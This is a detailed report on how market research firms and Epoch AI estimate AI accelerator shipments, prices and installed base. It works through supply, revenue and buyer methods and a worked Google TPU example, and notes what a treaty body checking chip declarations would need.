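# Proprietary industry estimates of AI chip shipments and installed base

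## The firms that count AI chips and what they sell

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind; Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work. No public register shows how many of these chips exist or who has them. Most of the figures in circulation come from market research firms, chiefly SemiAnalysis, TrendForce, Omdia and IDC. These firms estimate how many chips the makers produce, who buys them and how many are installed, and sell the estimates to subscribers. Journalists, investors and governments rely on these estimates but cannot see how the firms produced them. A New York Times article of July 2026, reprinted in part in Chip Briefing's newsletter *Weekly*, put the world's stock at about 20 million AI chips. The reporters wrote that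 the industry's lack of transparency makes computing capacity difficult to measure, and that they had relied on outside groups, including SemiAnalysis.

### Why outsiders have to estimate

Chipmakers mostly report revenue rather than units sold. Nvidia, the largest seller, publishes its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI, a research institute that makes its own chip estimates, adds up these quarterly figures to get $111.0 billion for the nine months to October 2025. Nvidia seldom gives unit counts, but in late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments outside China at 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Google publishes no volumes for its TPUs. Amazon has disclosed volumes for one chip, Trainium2, and the Chinese designer Cambricon reports units sold, but only for all its product lines together.

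To convert revenue into units, an analyst divides it by the average selling price, which varies widely between products. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a billion dollars of Nvidia sales could mean 67,000 to 100,000 H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, or 20,000 to 26,000 GB300s, its flagship in late 2025.

### The terms

Shipments are the units a vendor delivers in a given period. The installed base is the stock of chips in place at a given date, after retirements. Cumulative shipments exceed the installed base because chips can wait months for a building or a power connection, and old ones eventually leave service. Epoch AI's open dataset, *AI Chip Sales*, counts a chip once it is ready for installation, whether or not a data centre has switched it on. It does not subtract retired chips, on the reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the total.

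Chips also differ in power, so a bare count can mislead. Analysts often convert to H100-equivalents, a count weighted by rated computing speed, with one Nvidia H100 as the unit. Epoch AI's version is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio comes from specification sheets, and relative performance on real workloads can differ.

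Nvidia and AMD sell their accelerators to any permitted buyer. A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is an accelerator that one large company designs for its own use, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, though Google now also sells TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. Hyperscalers are the largest data-centre operators. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

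Analysts who count AI chips often discuss two scarce inputs, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory in one package. The main version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. HBM is the stacked memory in most advanced AI chips. A shortage of either limits how many chips manufacturers can finish, so analysts can estimate chip output from the supply of these inputs.

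### What each firm sells

SemiAnalysis comes closest to a full count of AI chips with its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, an Excel workbook with an online dashboard that the firm updates every quarter. It gives shipments and average selling prices for more than 85 products from 22 vendors, with history from 2021 and forecasts to 2030. Other modules cover wafers, packaging capacity and memory. The most relevant module here breaks down shipments and installed base by customer for more than 60 buyers: American and Chinese hyperscalers, large enterprises, specialised AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, startups and state-backed AI programmes. It also converts each buyer's chips into computing power, at both the theoretical peak and the rate that training runs achieve.

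The workbook's customers are hyperscalers, chip companies, their suppliers and investors. SemiAnalysis sells it only to institutions and quotes a price on request. The firm also names governments among the clients of a related research service. The workbook is one of fourteen such models, all separate from the firm's newsletter, whose subscribers do not get the data. Most people know the firm through the newsletter, which has more than 284,000 readers a month. The founder, Dylan Patel, told The Information that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published some of what it planned to present.

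TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that also tracks memory prices, sells its AI figures in several products. The core product is a quarterly Excel file. The edition for the end of 2025, *2025年第四季AI伺服器產業數據* (2025), has separate sheets for AI chips worldwide, for Nvidia, for AMD and for Intel and the rest, along with CoWoS use by chip supplier and memory per AI server. An earlier edition, *3Q24 AI Server Datasheet* (2024), had a list price of US$40,000. TrendForce's *2Q26 AI Diamond Datasheet* (2026) covers the cloud companies, with forecasts of each major company's server and rack shipments and estimates of where its data centres are. TrendForce also offers a written quarterly analysis of about sixteen pages and a bulletin every two weeks.

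TrendForce's headline figures are usually for AI servers, which are computers containing accelerators. Research firms define AI servers differently, and the number of chips in each varies by server model.

IDC, an American firm with more than 1,000 analysts, tracks servers and the money spent on them. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025) describes its Worldwide Quarterly Server Tracker as a database that clients receive as Excel files and online query tools. IDC sorts servers into those with GPUs, those with "other" accelerators (which include custom chips) and those with none. If a customer buys accelerators directly from the maker and installs them itself, IDC counts the server as having none. A second product, the AI Infrastructure Tracker, covers servers and storage that run AI applications. A reseller lists IDC's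 fourteen-page guide to its server categories at US$7,500.

Omdia, which is part of the publishing and events company Informa TechTarget, produces the *Data Center Server Tracker*. It covers vendors' market shares, investment by cloud companies and the adoption of servers with AI co-processors. A companion, the *Server Silicon Tracker*, covers the processors themselves, including GPUs and custom chips. Both are quarterly, and only subscribers can read them or ask the analysts questions.

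Smaller sources supplement these four. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese publisher that covers the electronics supply chain closely, sells individual reports and lists one on the server market at US$1,000 or US$1,500, depending on the option (DIGITIMES, 2026). Analysts at investment banks and brokerages such as HSBC, Morgan Stanley and Bernstein write estimates for clients, and newspapers quote them. In July 2026, for instance, the Wall Street Journal cited Bernstein's estimate that China's AI computing power was around 14% of the American level in 2025.

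### How paid figures reach the public

Almost no one except the firms' clients sees a full table. Other people see only pieces, many of which the firms release themselves as advertising. TrendForce's press release *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) is typical. It forecasts growth of more than 28% and splits the year's AI servers into 69.7% with GPUs and 27.8% with custom chips. It gives the sales department's address but not the number of servers.

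Some abstracts advertising paid reports give unit totals, but readers can't use them with much confidence. In April 2026, the abstract of TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) put the year's AI server shipments at more than two million. In July, the abstract of TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) put them at nearly 2.8 million, up about 30.5% from the year before. The July figures imply roughly 2.15 million servers in 2025, so a total only slightly above two million for 2026 would have meant no growth. The April wording may have been loose, or TrendForce may have raised its estimate or changed what it counts. Subscribers could check by comparing the tables in the two reports.

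IDC's free releases give more detail. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, report that servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, at an average price of nearly $170,200. Dividing revenue by price gives about 514,000 servers. The number of GPU servers fell 10.8% over the year, while revenue from them rose 28.1%. The release doesn't give the number of GPUs per server, so readers can't calculate how many chips these servers contained or tell whether that number rose or fell.

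In *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot*, a free slide deck from Omdia, Galabov (2026) forecasts that vendors will ship 71,000 racks with a power capacity above 100 kilowatts in 2026, "the vast majority" of them Nvidia's NVL72. If all of them were NVL72s, which hold 72 GPUs each, the total would be about 5 million GPUs. The GPU total is this report's calculation, not Omdia's, and the slides do not explain how Omdia arrived at 71,000 racks. The slides also carry a disclaimer that Omdia's materials are opinions and "are not representations of fact", and that the company accepts no liability for decisions based on them. Such disclaimers are routine, but this one matters to anyone who wants to base a legal finding on these numbers, because Omdia does not vouch for them.

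The most widely circulated estimates reach readers through the press. In December 2024 the Financial Times published Omdia's estimates of how many Nvidia Hopper chips different companies had bought that year, and other outlets repeated them. Fortune (2024) listed 485,000 for Microsoft, roughly 230,000 each for Tencent and ByteDance, and 224,000 for Meta. DatacenterDynamics, citing the Financial Times, also listed about 200,000 for Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google.

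Much detail was lost in the press accounts, neither of which gives a range of error. Fortune says the two Chinese companies purchased their chips, while DatacenterDynamics describes them as "ordering" chips, which may not all have shipped. "Hopper" also covers chips of very different strength. The H20 was the only version that Nvidia could legally sell to China for most of 2024, so Tencent's 230,000 chips probably represented far less computing power than Meta's 224,000. Google ranked last in Nvidia purchases, but it was building data centres around its own TPUs. The list may be a sound guide to who bought which Nvidia products, but it is a poor guide to who had the most computing power, which is how many people read it.

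News agencies also report on documents that their readers have not seen. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) describes an IDC report that Reuters had reviewed. According to the report, vendors shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025. The article switches between "cards", "chips" and a "server market" without defining any of them.

The definition of "AI chip" can change a total several times over. DIGITIMES's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (2025) puts shipments of "data center AI chips" at 30.5 million for 2024 alone, one and a half times the worldwide stock that the New York Times reported in mid-2026. The DIGITIMES figure includes the ordinary processors in AI servers and the chips that run their networks. The release explains this one sentence after the headline number, but readers who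 see only the number can't tell what it covers.

### An open dataset for comparison

Epoch AI's dataset is the main public alternative and the source of the New York Times' 20 million figure. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. The dataset is free to download, and Epoch AI publishes its reasoning for each chipmaker and the code for several of its models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the dataset's launch. Where it can, Epoch AI gives a range that it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. In most of these ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower. Its researchers are most confident about Nvidia and least about Amazon.

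Epoch AI's dataset is useful for checking other estimates because it is open, but it is not independent of them. Several of its Nvidia prices rely on published estimates from SemiAnalysis and HSBC, and its Huawei volumes combine outside analysts' estimates. If Epoch AI and a research firm agree about Huawei, they may be relying on the same analysts.

### The numbers a treaty would call for

A treaty body checking compliance with an international AI agreement would want three numbers from these estimates. It could compare them with the declarations (formal reports of chips) that states and companies submitted.

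One of these figures is the total number of AI chips ever made worldwide. If the declared chips added up to much less than that, somebody would be hiding some. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both estimate this total directly, and more public information is available about it than about the other figures.

Another is the total per country. The free material on this is mostly in dollars. For example, IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) assigns $67.9 billion of the quarter's spending to the United States and $7.8 billion to China. Epoch AI does give a chip figure for China, roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It covers what Chinese companies had, excluding smuggled chips and the computing power they used abroad, so it is not a count of the chips in China.

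The last is the total per owner. SemiAnalysis sells this for its 60-odd customers, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) estimates it publicly for the largest companies. An inspector would also ask who uses the chips, because most of the leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of use for five developers in September 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

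## How a shipment estimate is made

Analysts estimate AI chip shipments from factory output, sellers' reported revenue, or customers' spending. The arithmetic is simple in each case, but the inputs are hard to get because many are trade secrets that analysts also have to estimate.

### The supply route

TSMC makes processors on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across. It cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies, each of which is a processor or part of one. In the CoWoS process it mounts the working dies and their HBM stacks on a second wafer, then cuts that wafer into packages. An analyst who knows how many packaging wafers a chip designer used can estimate the designer's output:

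chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Yield is the share of the output that works. Processor wafers give a similar formula:

chips = processor wafers × chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Both formulas appear in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components, rearranged to run from chips back to wafers.

TSMC does not publish how many packaging wafers it can process. Epoch AI takes the capacity to be 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, based on figures from SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website, and from TrendForce. It assumes that capacity grew linearly between the two dates. Using the midpoint of each range gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025, of which Epoch AI assigns 377,000 to Nvidia.

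The number of packages per wafer depends mostly on package size. Epoch AI adds up the area of a chip's dies and memory stacks and calculates how many such packages fit on a wafer. Yields are harder to find out. Epoch AI assumes 95–99% for the older version of CoWoS and somewhat less for the newer version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need. For processor dies, it puts typical yields at 50–85%, with large dies at the lower end. If an analyst could not narrow that range for a particular chip, the highest estimate would be 70% above the lowest.

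Processor wafers are easier to count than packaging wafers, but packaging is a much better guide to the number of AI chips. Processor wafers can be counted from TSMC's revenue, which it reports for each generation of its manufacturing process. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at about $20,000 each. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced processor wafers in 2025, and that Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four. The same four companies used about 87% of the CoWoS packaging capacity.

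Memory offers a check on the result:

cost of memory needed = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Micron, one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), estimated the whole HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. If HBM costs $15 a gigabyte, each chip needs $4,320 of memory, and the year's entire supply would be enough for about 8 million B300s. An estimate of 10 million would then look impossible. But at $10 a gigabyte, the supply would be enough for about 12 million, and the same estimate would be possible. Only the memory makers and their customers know the contract prices, so everyone else has to work from a range of possible prices.

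The supply route can be wrong even when the capacity figure is right. One source of error is the split of capacity among customers, which TSMC does not disclose. The bank JP Morgan assigned 96,000 packaging wafers for 2025 to Broadcom, the chip company that supplies Google's TPUs, while Epoch AI assigned 81,000 to those TPUs. At the same number of chips per wafer, JP Morgan's figure implies 19% more chips. It may include chips that Broadcom made for Meta, but Epoch AI could not explain the difference because the bank's method is not public.

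Idle capacity is another source of error. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025 but only 83–86% in the later quarters. Smaller designers took some of the rest, but some probably stood unused, so an estimate that assumed full use would have counted chips that TSMC never made.

TSMC also made chips that Nvidia had not sold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s (upgraded H100s) at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, new American export rules had stopped sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI estimates from the write-off that this was 600,000 to 700,000 chips. A count based on packaging would include all of these chips, unlike a count based on sales.

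Finally, chips are made before they are sold. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip ships, so it places two-thirds of the packaging for a quarter's shipments in the quarter before. For processor wafers, Epoch AI's component methodology uses a lag of 10 weeks, its *FAQ* gives 12, and a short analysis uses 16. Choices like these probably help explain why the short analysis puts the four designers' share at more than 90% of packaging capacity and 12% of advanced processor wafers, slightly above the methodology's figures. These choices have a modest effect over a whole year but can have a larger one in a single quarter, and Epoch AI advises readers to trust the annual totals more.

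### The revenue route

The revenue route needs only a division:

chips = revenue from the product ÷ average selling price

Revenue is the best-documented input because listed companies must publish it, but they report it by division and rarely by product. Nvidia's executives give some product detail when they discuss quarterly results. For example, they told investors that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025.

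AMD discloses less, reporting a single figure for data-centre revenue that covers both its AI chips and its ordinary server processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales dataset puts the AI share at 25% to 40% of the $3.24 billion total, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The top of that range is about 60% above the bottom, before the analyst assumes anything about price.

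Only the seller and the buyer know the price of a sale. Large customers get discounts, and the price also depends on what they bought. In 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost about $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per GPU. Nvidia sells both bare GPUs and complete servers, and an analyst who divided revenue from complete servers by the price of a bare GPU would overcount GPUs by about 40%. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for both kinds of sale rather than trying to separate them.

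Prices also change quickly. IDC's figures imply 514,000 GPU servers for the second quarter of 2026, but that number depends on the quarter's average price. Stolarski and colleagues report that the average was about $118,600 a year earlier. Vendors attribute the increase mainly to the cost of memory and storage chips and to component shortages. At the old price, the same revenue would imply 737,000 servers, and an analyst using it would have reported 28% growth in a quarter when the number of servers fell.

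### The buyer route

The buyer route has two versions, one for budgets and one for orders:

chips = capital spending × share spent on AI servers ÷ server cost per chip

chips = AI servers ordered × chips per server

The large cloud companies publish their capital spending, which covers land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Google, for example, does not consistently report how much of it goes to AI. Analysts therefore estimate the share, often from past years, but it changes. In October 2026 TrendForce's *AI Server / Data Center* page carried a forecast that memory would take more than half of the capital spending of the major American and Chinese cloud companies. If memory takes a larger share of a budget, the same budget buys fewer accelerators, and an analyst who kept last year's ratio would count too many chips. Timing also complicates the estimate,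 because IDC's analysts report that buyers now secure parts and finished systems further ahead to guard against price rises and shortages.

Server orders are more direct evidence of chip shipments. The companies that assemble servers know how many each customer ordered, so an analyst with good contacts among them can count orders customer by customer. IDC estimates that 53.9% of the world's server revenue in the second quarter of 2026 went to manufacturers that sell directly to large operators, a channel it calls ODM Direct (ODM means original design manufacturer). That channel has no retail price or dealer network to observe, so the analyst depends on what the manufacturers and their suppliers reveal.

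A public statement can sometimes replace private contacts, but it has to be interpreted carefully. Nvidia said that by April 2025 hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of its 72-GPU racks a week, which would be about 936,000 GPUs over a 13-week quarter. From revenue, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold about 651,000 Blackwell GPUs between April and June 2025, so an estimate based only on Nvidia's statement would have been 44% higher. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since Nvidia described a rate at one moment, and racks that customers installed in one quarter may have counted as sales in another.

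### What the firms say about their methods

Of the four main firms, SemiAnalysis gives the fullest public account of its method. It bases its shipment figures on "equipment requirements, wafer starts, and packaging orders". This is the supply route with an extra step at the beginning, because a factory's machines limit how many wafers it can process. SemiAnalysis then makes two counts for each product. For the supply count, it adds up the chips that manufacturers could make, given the processor wafers, packaging bookings and memory makers' plans. For the demand count, it tracks actual shipments "independently of what the capacity implies". Analysts reconcile the two into a single figure, and SemiAnalysis treats a gap between them as the first sign of a shortage.

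SemiAnalysis names more of the sources for its other models. For its chip factory model, it lists estimates of wafers per machine, company filings, customs data and its own research. For its data centre model, it lists building permits, property records, freedom-of-information requests, power data and satellite images, covering more than 5,000 sites. These data centre sources could support the buyer route, since a building's power supply limits how many chips can run there.

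SemiAnalysis does not explain publicly how it learns of packaging bookings or where it gets the shipment figures in the demand view. It also does not disclose which view it uses when the two differ, or how far off it expects the final figure to be.

TrendForce publicly explains its method in one sentence, which it has hardly changed in years. In the 2024 edition of its datasheet, TrendForce wrote that it combines its expertise in chip manufacturing and servers with "the supply chain" to "accurately estimate AI chip shipments". The Chinese text for the edition at the end of 2025 is nearly identical. The contents pages give a little more detail. The 2025 workbook has sheets on CoWoS and memory, and the July 2026 report includes a forecast of how demand for TSMC's packaging capacity will divide among its main customers.

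So TrendForce has the inputs for the supply route. But the contents page doesn't show whether TrendForce estimates packaging first and derives the chips from it, or estimates the chips from other evidence and derives the packaging, as Epoch AI does. TrendForce also collects information for the buyer route in its AI Diamond Datasheet on the cloud companies. According to TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* listing, the third-quarter edition also covers power, cooling and networking.

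IDC sells descriptions of its methods. A nine-page guide to the definitions and "measurement methodologies" behind its ODM Direct figures costs US$7,500. In the guide's public summary, Leon Kao, a research manager at IDC, calls the firm's work on the component supply chain "critical" but does not explain how that work is used in the figures. IDC's *Worldwide Wallet* paper describes how the firm estimates individual customers' technology spending, vendor by vendor. According to the paper's summary, the estimates combine IDC's existing datasets with its analysts' expertise. This is a form of the buyer route, but the summary does not mention AI chips. Subscribers may well know more about both methods than the public summaries disclose.

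Omdia's public description of its server tracker lists subjects that would suit the buyer route, but it does not explain how Omdia gets from those data to a number of chips.

### A worked example: Google's TPU

Epoch AI's calculation for Google's TPUs is public, so readers can follow the estimate from beginning to end. It uses the revenue route, but with Broadcom's revenue instead of Google's. Google designs the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom completes the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Google's purchases are therefore part of Broadcom's reported revenue.

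Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, which was almost exactly $20 billion in the financial year to early November 2025. Part of that came from networking chips. Broadcom's managers said custom accelerators made up about 65% of AI revenue in the third quarter, so Epoch AI applies that share to the whole year and gets $13 billion.

Epoch AI next estimates Google's share of the $13 billion. The evidence for 2024 was unusually good because Meta, Broadcom's other main customer for custom chips, disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta had to disclose this because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Epoch AI subtracted Meta's spending and put Google's at $7 billion to $7.5 billion. For 2025, it relies on estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of the custom-chip revenue, which gives roughly $12 billion. It compares this with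 a simple version of the buyer route. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025, and if its TPU purchases grew at the same rate, they would have come to $12 billion to $13 billion.

To convert dollars into a number of chips, Epoch AI needs a price per chip, which neither company publishes. It estimates the price from the production cost, which it calculates by adding up the costs of the processor die, the memory, the packaging and the remaining parts, such as the circuit board and power delivery. The estimated production cost is $4,600 to $5,500 for the TPU v7, Google's newest model at the end of 2025, and $1,600 to $1,900 for the smaller v6e. Epoch AI used much the same approach to estimate the production cost of Nvidia's B200.

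Broadcom then adds its profit. Gross margin is the share of the selling price that remains after production costs, so:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI assumes a margin of around 60%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would then sell for $12,500. At a margin of 50% it would sell for $10,000, and at 65% for about $14,300. The evidence for the margin is thin, consisting of one estimate of 55% from the bank UBS and remarks by Broadcom's managers to investors. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall 75%. Later comments pointed to a lower margin, but in early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45–50%. Epoch AI simulates the costs and margins together and gets a median price of about $12,000 for the v7 and $4,100 for the v6e.

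The last input, the mix of models, affects the total more than any other. The whole $12 billion would have bought Google about 2.9 million v6e chips or 1 million v7 chips. Google does not disclose the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. In its January 2026 data, the median estimates for January to early November 2025 add up to about 2.35 million TPUs, of which 87% are v6e. That share cannot be checked against Broadcom's accounts.

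The inputs also change from year to year. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for its second quarter of fiscal 2026 and expected networking to make up 40% of it and custom chips 60%. An analyst who still used 65% would have overestimated spending on custom chips by about 8%.

### What a different price does

Epoch AI compared its TPU price estimates with outside ones. An unnamed semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, all close to Epoch AI's medians. For the v7, the same firm estimated $8,000, The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000.

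Suppose Google spends $10 billion on v7 chips. At $8,000 each it gets 1.25 million, and at $12,000 it gets 0.83 million. The gap is about 420,000 chips, or nearly a million H100-equivalents. It comes entirely from the difference in assumed price, so better data on Broadcom's revenue would not reduce it.

The sources agreed on the older chips but not on the newest, the v7. This makes current figures less certain, because Google planned to make the v7 in large numbers during 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter of that year includes about 310,000 v7 chips, compared with 131,000 v6e chips.

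### Simulated ranges

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so a single number would seem more precise than it is. Epoch AI therefore uses a Monte Carlo simulation. Its researchers give each uncertain input a range of plausible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and Epoch AI's 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

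Epoch AI's data for the third quarter of 2025 show how much the width of these ranges varies:

| Chip | Low (5th percentile) | Median | High (95th percentile) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 461,000 | 541,000 | 638,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 563,000 | 729,000 | 921,000 | 1.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 24,000 | 51,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 |

The B300's range is the narrowest because Nvidia reports its revenue and comments on the product mix. The TPU v7 had only just entered production, and its share of the mix was largely a matter of judgement.

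These ranges are useful, but they cover only the uncertainties that the researchers thought to include. For example, the 90% range for the v7's price is $9,800 to $14,700. If the research firm's figure of $8,000 is correct, the real price is below that range, and Epoch AI's count of v7s is probably too low. For Huawei, Epoch AI has no revenue model to simulate, so its researchers set the ranges for unit numbers by hand. In the dataset's notes, they describe these ranges as "relatively unprincipled" and ask readers not to take them too literally.

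In its short analysis of chip components, Epoch AI draws each input independently of the others, but real errors may occur together. For example, a large die on a new manufacturing process could have both a poor die yield and a poor packaging yield. If the errors push the result in the same direction, the true range is wider than the simulated one.

Even so, this is far more than the research firms offer the public. TrendForce's forecast of AI server shipments for 2026 and the JP Morgan wafer figures that Epoch AI cites both come without a range.

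### When agreement between routes is evidence

Agreement between two methods supports an estimate only if the methods rely on different inputs. Suppose two analysts both take the v7's price from the article in The Information. Both will conclude that $10 billion bought 0.83 million chips. If the price was really $8,000, both estimates are a third too low.

Epoch AI's component dataset takes its chip numbers from Epoch's sales dataset, which estimates them from revenue. It converts those numbers into wafers and memory and compares the result with the available supply. This comparison can show that the revenue-based count is too high, but it does not provide a second, independent count.

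This check is better at catching estimates that are too high than ones that are too low. The four chip designers Epoch AI covers used about 87% of an estimated 645,000 packaging wafers in 2025. If Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia chips were 25% lower, the calculation would only show more spare capacity, which wouldn't reveal an error. If the estimate were 25% higher, the four designers would have needed about 655,000 wafers, slightly more than TSMC's estimated capacity. Even that excess might go unnoticed, because Epoch AI's sources allow for a capacity anywhere from 600,000 to 690,000 wafers.

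In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers accounted for only 64% of the HBM market, which left about $2.65 billion of memory unexplained. Epoch AI connects this gap with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped around 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, worth perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.

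Epoch AI also compares its results with outside estimates and finds them close, but some of those estimates come from sources that had supplied some of its inputs. It uses SemiWiki's figures to help estimate total packaging capacity, then checks its results against SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of packaging. It uses TrendForce both as a source for the same capacity figures and as a check on the shares of HBM. Epoch AI takes Nvidia prices from SemiAnalysis, so a match between the two organisations' Nvidia totals would be weaker evidence than it seemed. The comparisons still have some value, since a source can be wrong about capacity and right about market shares, but five matching estimates may contain only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

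A comparison of estimates for 3-nanometre wafers is more convincing. Epoch AI divided TSMC's published revenue by an assumed price per wafer, and its figures for the four quarters of 2025 were 4% to 13% above those of SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis lists wafers per machine and customs data among the sources for its factory model, so at least part of its evidence probably differed from Epoch AI's. But it also lists company filings, and it does not disclose how much weight it gives each source.

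The same difficulty applies to SemiAnalysis's practice of counting every chip twice. Two independent counts would be valuable evidence, particularly if customers could see how much they differed before analysts reconciled them. But according to the product description, SemiAnalysis provides reconciled shipments, and two counts no longer confirm each other once analysts have adjusted them to match. To judge the result, a treaty body would need the original counts and the source of each input.

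## From chips shipped to chips installed, by owner and country

To get from shipments to the installed base, an analyst adds up past shipments and leaves out the chips that have gone out of service:

installed base = sum over all past periods of (chips shipped in the period × share of them still in service)

Suppose vendors shipped 100,000 chips in 2022 and 200,000 in 2023, and that 70% of the first batch and 90% of the second still run. The installed base is 70,000 + 180,000 = 250,000 chips.

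The shares are hard to find because owners rarely announce when they remove chips. The equation also leaves out the wait between delivery and first use, sales of used chips, and the difference in power between old and new models.

### Retirement and resale

Epoch AI's own growth figures make it possible to test its reason for not subtracting retired chips. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. Suppose that growth had always been this fast, that vendors sold 100 units of computing power in the latest year, and that every chip works for a fixed number of years and then stops. With a three-year lifetime, the installed base is 100 + 40 + 16 = 156 units. With a six-year lifetime, three older years add another 10. The result changes a great deal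 if sales grow more slowly:

| Yearly growth in sales | 3-year life | 4-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life | Increase from 3 to 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 156 | 162 | 165 | 166 | 6% |
| 1.5 times | 211 | 241 | 260 | 274 | 30% |
| No growth | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 100% |

So Epoch AI's shortcut is reasonable for total computing power while sales keep growing at the recent rate. It is less reliable for the number of chips, which grows more slowly because each new model is more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2024 and about the same number in 2025, so the bottom row is more accurate for a fleet like Google's. The bottom row would also matter more if a treaty held down production, because old chips would then make up much more of the stock.

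Nobody outside the operating companies knows how long chips actually stay in use, and owners have reasons both to replace them early and to keep them. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) quotes a December 2024 interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company was short of power but no longer short of chips. An owner in that position gains by replacing old chips early, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt. On Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of computing equipment runs about 680 H100s, or enough Blackwells to equal 860 H100s. But customers still want to rent older GPUs, so Epoch AI assumes that the cloud company CoreWeave will retire none in 2026.

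A company may sell the chips it retires to another company. Resale does not change the world total, but it makes the totals for owners and countries wrong. Epoch AI's owner estimates are mostly based on new sales, so a resold chip is still counted under its first buyer.

### Chips that are waiting

CoreWeave publishes enough to show how delivery and operation come apart. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2024, using 360 megawatts. During 2025 it reported only its power capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI therefore estimates the new GPUs from power:

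chips added = power added ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server

An H100 needs about 1,470 watts on this basis and a B300 about 2,260. The extra 490 megawatts could run 333,000 H100s or 217,000 B300s, so the number of GPUs depends on which models CoreWeave installed. Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China and estimates about 247,000 GPUs. As a check, it calculates that the whole fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in rent during the year, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

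The mix of models changes every quarter, so Epoch AI also has to assume how long CoreWeave's chips waited before use. It assumes three months for the first half of 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates in its write-up that 79,000 chips were still waiting at the end of December, but its total for CoreWeave, 520,000, is only about 23,000 more than the number in operation. CoreWeave would have needed roughly 79,000 chips for all of the next quarter's expansion, which may explain the discrepancy.

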